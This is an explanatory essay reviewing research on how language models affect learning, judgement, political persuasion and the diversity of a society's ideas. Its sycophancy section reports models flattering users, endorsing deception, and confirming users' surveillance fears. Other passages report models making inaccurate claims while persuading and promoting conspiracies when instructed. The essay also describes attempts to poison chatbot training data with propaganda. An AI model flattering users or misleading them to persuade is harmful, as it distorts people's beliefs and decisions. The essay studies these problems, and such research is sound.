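AI mostly harms learning when it does the task people are supposed to be learning. The Turkish pupils needed to learn to solve problems, and GPT Base solved the problems for them. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested what students knew about a subject, and students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. If the aim had been to learn how to write, the same help might have harmed their learning.

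Incentives probably matter too. Contractor and Reyes gave their students a reason to ask for explanations by telling them they would be tested and paying them according to how well they did, whereas a pupil who wants to finish her homework quickly has a reason to ask just for the answer.

### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. They recorded the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from the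 essay they had just handed in, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

Weaker brain activity while using ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although many news reports took it as evidence of that. Copying a paragraph takes less work than composing one, so weaker activity is expected. Similarly, someone who takes a taxi uses her legs less than someone who walks, but this does not show that her legs have become weaker.

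The claim of a lasting effect depends on a fourth session, up to four months after the first, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues found that their brain activity was still weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along, and called the effect "cognitive debt". But only 18 people returned for this session, split between two groups. The ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times.

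Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the MIT paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how it reports results. They also doubt that other researchers could reproduce the analysis. The finding about quotations is easy to believe, because people remember little of what they did not write. But the evidence for cognitive debt is too weak to support conclusions about the population.

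### Doctors who already had the skill

While students who copy answers fail to gain a skill, experts who rely on AI could lose one they already have. The main evidence for this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system, which analyses images and is not a language model, marks suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

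The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill this fast would be striking.

The patients may have differed between the two periods, though, and the doctors became much busier. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly giving some doctors the system and regularly testing all of them without it.

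Results from other professions are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Experienced lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can see what is good about it. If this pattern is common, AI could widen the gap between experts and people still learning.

### Longer studies

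None of these randomised experiments followed people for more than a few months, and most lasted less than a day. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), which ran longer than most, had undergraduates attempt problems with AI support before a lesson. Over the next seven weeks, students assigned to regularly practise recalling the material learned more than those who studied with AI however they liked. Everyone in the study used AI, so it cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

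*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between longer and shorter periods of AI use. This is mildly reassuring, but even the long periods in this literature are very short compared with a school career.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of data from ordinary use of ALEKS, an American maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In placement tests, the same shift appeared only when students worked unsupervised,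 which strongly suggests that they were using AI.

Students also seem to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would have about a 53% chance. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The fall in supervised scores was measured from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both the fall and the rise. But cheating alone would explain the rise, and something else could have contributed to the fall. For example, literacy has been stagnating or declining in many countries, and poor readers would have more trouble with word problems than with graphs. The time students spent on supervised word problems stayed steady, which counts somewhat against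 this explanation. The researchers also tracked topics over the ten years rather than individual students, so they can't tell whether the students who relied most on AI learned least.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement. This was not true of those who had reached elite international contests, and for some of them a shift towards AI was associated with better results in contests that ban it. The paper suggests that such contests select people who practise alongside AI and exclude those who let it replace practice. The programmers chose whether to use AI, so those who improved slowly may have turned to it because they were struggling.

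*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only in small groups. AI companies can observe millions of users, but they see the work people produce, not what they could do alone. The paper acknowledges that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

The philosophical worry is more about understanding than test scores. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that someone who accepts a reliable answer without knowing the reasons for it may be right but cannot defend or check the belief. He thinks professionals and citizens will do their jobs worse if enough people stop asking for reasons. He offers no data, and a society can manage without most people knowing the reasons, as long as some specialists still do. Evidence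 that trainee programmers miss errors, or that doctors get worse at spotting them, is therefore more worrying than evidence that the average person has forgotten how to add fractions.

### Flattering advice

A language model can also affect people's judgement by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the human advisers did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

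One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models' answers favoured the writer 51% of the time. Random answers would also have favoured the writer about half the time, so the comparison with human advisers on everyday questions is better evidence that models lean towards approval.

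Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of such approval on 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot that took their side about as readily as commercial models do, and the other half got one that did not. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

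In the other two experiments, people read a reply about an imaginary quarrel. The effects there were larger and did not shrink when participants believed the reply came from an AI system. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not been flattered.

People rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. Some called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Two neighbours in a dispute over a fence could therefore each consult a chatbot and become more certain that they are right, because each thinks a neutral judge has agreed with them.

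The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler, not from flattery making them more stubborn. Participants also answered immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel often takes that side too, although a chatbot is available at any hour and for as long as the person wants to talk.

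### How often conversations distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude during one week of December 2025. They searched for conversations that could give users false beliefs or replace their own moral judgements or personal decisions. To protect privacy, they used Claude itself to read and rate the conversations.

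The study found a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The usual cause was that Claude flattered users, rather than that it made things up. For example, when some users thought their families or the government were watching them, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

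Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues point out that even though severe risks of distorting beliefs are rare, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry one.

These rates are shares of conversations, not of people. If the 0.048% were spread evenly across users, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 38% chance of at least one that distorted their beliefs. If a few vulnerable people accounted for nearly all of them, almost everyone else would have none. The study looked at each conversation separately, so the results don't show which case is closer to the truth. They also don't show what users would have believed without Claude, since many arrived with their suspicions already formed and pressed Claude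 to agree.

The counts could be too high or too low. Claude's ratings usually came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still be wrong. People who act on bad advice also seldom return to report it, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a minimum.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others. Companies have long trained their models on such ratings, which could teach the models to flatter. Moderate and severe risks became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. To find out whether flattery changes people over time, a company could randomly give some consenting users a less agreeable model for a year, then ask the people around them how well those users take criticism.

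## Can language models change what a population believes?

A chatbot that flatters its users makes them more confident in what they already think. A political campaign would want one that changes the minds of people who disagree, and researchers have tested how well language models do this. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate it again. A control group skips the conversation. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

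### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by about 9 points, or 15 if they had initially disagreed with the statement being discussed.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had changed the later stages of training. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, which counts against the popular fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting personal information. *Testing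 theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than either approach.

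More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with another AI system, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81% of them accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of features would move people by 16 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26. Models in those conditions made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive models would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, along with three times as many accurate ones.

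The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. He also warns that accurate claims can mislead by what they omit.

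In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Telling the models to use facts made Anthropic's and xAI's models more persuasive, but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. In the same experiments, a campaign video raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, and chatbots raised it by 20.

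### Conversations before elections

In a December 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin, Rand and others tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. In the United States, two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

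The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 national elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports an effect of more than 10 points in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible explanation is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, whereas few people had firm opinions about psychedelics.

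The models were again most persuasive when they used evidence, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. An AI system that checked their claims rated most of them as accurate, but found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. This difference was probably not just a bias in the checker, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated those models' claims as less accurate.

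Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale still prefers the same candidate, so a shift of 4 points does not mean that 4% of people changed their vote. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, which may have made them more cautious than they would be with a hidden campaigner.

### How long the effects last

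Vargiu and Nai reported that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after the same period.

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved people by 4.6 points more than that. Debaters who then practised against the AI system did not improve significantly.

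The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model normally produced 294 words in less than a second. This let the model make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 under those limits. Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

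The researchers asked the same people for their opinions again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. It is surprising that any of the models' effect lasted that long after a single conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

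Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign could have political effects by mobilising supporters even if it changed few people's beliefs. However, signing a petition is easy, and the results could be different for actions that require more effort.

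### From a paid conversation to a population

The researchers paid people in these experiments to talk to a model, but a real campaign first has to persuade people to start the conversation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how persuasive it is.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In one of their experiments, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks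 later.

The effect on a whole electorate is the product of three numbers:

effect = share who engage × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts

The table illustrates what could happen in a country with 10 million voters, but it isn't a forecast. A shift of one point means that one in every hundred people who talk to the model changes sides. The first row uses the figures from the Meta advertisement. The other rows assume that a fifth of voters discuss politics with a chatbot they already use, and that the chatbot favours one side.

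| Case | Share who engage | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Effect on all voters | Voters who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement invites people to chat | 0.9% | 13 points | 38% | 0.04 points | 4,400 |
| A popular chatbot favours one side | 20% | 10 points | 33% | 0.66 points | 66,000 |
| The same chatbot, several months later | 20% | 10 points | 14% | 0.28 points | 28,000 |
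| A rival chatbot undoes three quarters of the shift | 20% | 2.5 points | 33% | 0.17 points | 16,500 |

Any of these effects could decide an election as close as the 2016 US presidential election. But in every case more than 99% of voters stay on the same side, so the effects are far too small to change what a population believes.

Chatbots are also not obviously cheaper than advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This calculation assumes that chatbots work as well in real life as in a paid survey, but that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote.

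Outside the experiments, people also choose what to read, and a voter can close a chatbot that argues for the other party. In the experiments, the model's side was chosen at random. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to persuade. Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive.

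Rival campaigns may cancel each other out if they have equally good models and reach the same people. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that the companies that build the models could still decide which positions their models promote. Such a company could easily find an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The concern resembles the one about who controls TikTok's algorithm, and outsiders would find a small bias similarly hard to detect. The largest plausible effects therefore come from chatbots that people already trust, rather than ones campaigns have to advertise.

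### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can make beliefs more accurate. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported results for 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their own reasons with evidence, belief fell by about 20% (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale), and the effect was still there two months later. This challenged the common view that evidence cannot change such people's minds because the theories meet a psychological need.

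The original figures call for some caution because *Science* later published an expression of concern, an official warning to readers about a paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned of problems that made some of their numbers hard to reproduce. They found that the paper and the published analysis used different rules for excluding participants. In September 2026 they added correction files to the study's public data record, which now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The 20% figure predates this correction.

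Later experiments support the general finding, though members of the same team ran several of them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, when a model had much less evidence to use. They found that conversations could still reduce belief in the new theories. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the method worked whether people thought they were talking to a human or to AI, so the arguments themselves seem to have changed people's minds, rather than any special trust in machines.

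But models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people were not inherently harder to mislead than to inform. A later correction could reverse the effect, and models instructed to say only accurate things were far worse at promoting conspiracies. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether models make beliefs more accurate therefore depends heavily on how companies train them and what instructions people give them.

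Costello and colleagues also asked people to write mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory had a large positive effect on these posts, while those that promoted one had little effect. Nobody knows whether real posts follow the same pattern, but if they did, corrections would spread further than the false beliefs, countering the tendency of exaggerated stories to spread faster than accurate ones.

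Corrections also have to attract an audience, and people who distrust official accounts may be the least likely to start a conversation with a chatbot that disagrees with them. But some people do want to learn, and Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking to AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

### Helping groups find common ground

Language models might also help people who disagree reach decisions together. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each one. The members then criticise the leading statement,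 and the system revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and that members' views moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and that the statements took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison does not show that AI is better than a skilled mediator.

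Critics such as Volpe object that designing a system to maximise consensus is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas, who did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this objection by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what they deeply believe. A mediator could also help a group by showing its members exactly where they disagree, so that they can vote on those points.

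In an earlier experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to word each message. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the issue. These improvements could matter more to a society that has to settle disputes than a shift of a few points in opinion.

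It is less clear that mediation could work for a whole country. Some groups are much less willing to take part if AI is involved. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read the statements, write replies and come back as the discussion changes.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Most of these experiments involve one model and one person, but a propagandist could use many models at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that run fake accounts, cooperate and adapt to how people respond. Bostrom is a co-author of the paper, which *Science* published in 2026.

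Such accounts could do harm even if each one is not very persuasive, because people also judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. In the Glastonbury example, anyone who secretly controlled the first two cars could send the whole queue down the wrong road. Fake accounts could likewise make a fringe view look popular, or make people who hold a common view think they are alone and keep quiet. Schroeder and colleagues warn about what could happen, but they do not measure any effects so far, and they say the eventual impact is not predetermined.

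Real campaigns have already used some of these methods. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. An OpenAI investigator said in June 2025 that using AI had not generally increased engagement with the covert campaigns the company had found.

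AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce. In a 2025 paper, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russia-linked website that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. They found that it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that these were about as persuasive to readers as the earlier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their work on expert persuaders that, by 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with the public. Their sources include Anthropic's threat report of September 2026.

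Reports from AI companies are incomplete because a company can see how people misuse its own models, but not what they do with models on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 experiments that, with extra training, a small, freely available model could become as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Successful campaigns could therefore go unnoticed, though this is not evidence that they exist. So far, the public evidence shows that propagandists use AI to produce more material and run more accounts, but not that they have changed the beliefs of a large population. Platforms could help settle the question by letting researchers compare users who saw such accounts with similar users who did not, as Eady and colleagues did for the Russian campaign of 2016.

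### Are Russian sites steering chatbots?

A propagandist might also try to change what ordinary chatbots tell their users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A month before NewsGuard's report, a research group called the American Sunlight Project had concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

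NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Attempts to influence language models in this way became known as "LLM grooming."

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about pro-Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. For example, a chatbot that searches the web for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that invented it.

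The two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its figure therefore measures how easily chatbots fail more than what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues asked few questions of few chatbots and call their work a preliminary audit. Companies also update their chatbots often, so either result could soon be out of date. In an informal check published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

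The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap in coverage. Lawfare describes some chatbot errors as accidental effects of false stories spreading online and others as the result of direct attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such data voids. Russia may well be trying to influence chatbots, but a large number of articles is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

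The remedy depends on where a chatbot got its false claims. If it learned them during training, its developer would have to filter the data or retrain the model. If it found them by searching, the developer could make it rely on better sources or indicate when it had found none, and journalists could publish accurate reports for it to find. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking the same questions with web search on and off.

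## Do language models make a society's ideas more alike and its knowledge thinner?

Language models could change what a society thinks even if nobody intends them to. When millions of people ask the same few systems for ideas and advice, their ideas may become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. People may also stop producing the new knowledge those systems depend on, which could in theory lead to "knowledge collapse". Either could happen without the other. Architects who all consult one AI system might design similar buildings while engineering knowledge keeps growing, or a profession might stop learning anything new while its members still hold different views.

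### Why models favour common answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this favours common phrases and views over rare ones. The common views in the training data come disproportionately from English speakers, richer countries and wealthier people.

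Prediction only partly explains why language models give similar answers. Suppose half of all writers compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a healer. A model that learned these figures perfectly and chose its answers in proportion to them would be as varied as the writers. Variety shrinks when something makes the model favour likely answers more strongly. If it squared each probability and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, the river's share would rise to 66% and the healer's would fall to 11%. If it always chose the likeliest answer, it would compare time to a river every time.

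This narrowing seems to happen largely after the initial training, when developers train a model on examples of good answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage. The larger version gave the answer most common among other models 23% of the time after its initial training and 54% of the time after learning from examples. Some of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Before learning from examples, the model already ranked the most common answer above its main alternatives in 68% of categories, so the examples mostly strengthened an existing preference.

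Shared answers matter because, as with the Glastonbury drivers, a crowd judges best when its members make their mistakes independently. If each pair of people's errors has a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* people is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging the opinions of a million people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reduces error only about as much as averaging ten independent opinions. People may still judge better than before if the model they all consult is very accurate, but averaging their opinions cannot remove the model's mistakes.

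### The same answer from 105 models

Consulting several models helps little if they give the same answers. Parikh gave 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency in print does not fully explain these choices. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables and potato appeared only four times in 828 answers.

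People's answers are more varied. In surveys of American students from around 2004, 31% named oak first. Across the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Countries were one of the two exceptions, as 66% of students named the United States and the models hardly ever did. Even when 44 of the models were asked to name an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

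The students had listed as many examples as they could, so the comparison is not exact. It also does no harm if every model names the oak when asked for a favourite tree. The results show that models share many default choices, but are weaker evidence about how models advise people or argue.

Longer answers are harder to compare. Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind". They used software that scores how alike two texts are, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also scored above 0.8, partly because they shared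 a subject and a style. Pairs of the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 models, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river and 14% to a weaver. The answers were very similar, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would do so today if asked the same question. The researchers tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

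Users can get more variety by changing their instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

### Better stories that resemble each other

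*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and variety. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. A random third worked alone, and the others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

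Readers rated stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Writers who scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained most, and those who scored highest hardly gained at all. But the stories by people with access to AI were more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get a narrower choice.

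*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes a large experiment with the opposite result. Participants thought of new uses for an object after seeing some examples. When the examples included AI ideas, the participants' own ideas became more diverse as a group, but on average they were neither more nor less creative. One plausible reason for the difference is that these participants saw AI ideas mixed with human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a starting point and tended to follow it. AI may therefore increase variety when people use it alongside many other sources and reduce it when it replaces them.

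Sourati and colleagues cite non-experimental evidence that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. They also cite a finding that AI-written college application essays resemble those of wealthier applicants and vary less than essays written by people. Some uniformity is useful, since AI help can make messages clearer and friendlier. Similar wording also doesn't necessarily mean similar thinking, because two scientists can describe opposite conclusions in the same style.

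### Language models compared with web search

Facts matter more than metaphors to a society's ability to reason. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured epistemic diversity, meaning the variety of claims about the world that a model makes. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the diversity score is:

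D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score drops to about 1.8, because a reader would rarely see the other three.

Newer models mostly scored higher than older ones, which counts against the idea that models are steadily narrowing. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 2,621, but the top 40 pages from a Google search scored 3,110, about 19% more. Models scored higher when they could draw on search results. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of their training data. On topics about particular countries, the answers reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version for five of the eight countries compared.

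Parikh found a less encouraging trend in one-word answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, though some recent Claude models became less so, and there was no clear trend across all the companies after accounting for model size. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn more facts and still name the same tree as other models when asked for its favourite.

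A high diversity score is not always good, because Wright and colleagues measured variety rather than accuracy. A model that invented facts would score well, and so would a set of web pages full of rumours. They also compared many answers with many pages, whereas a person with a question usually reads only one or two of either. The results are therefore better evidence of what a whole population could come across than of what any one user learns.

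### How knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of knowledge collapse. It assumes that good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand any diseases.

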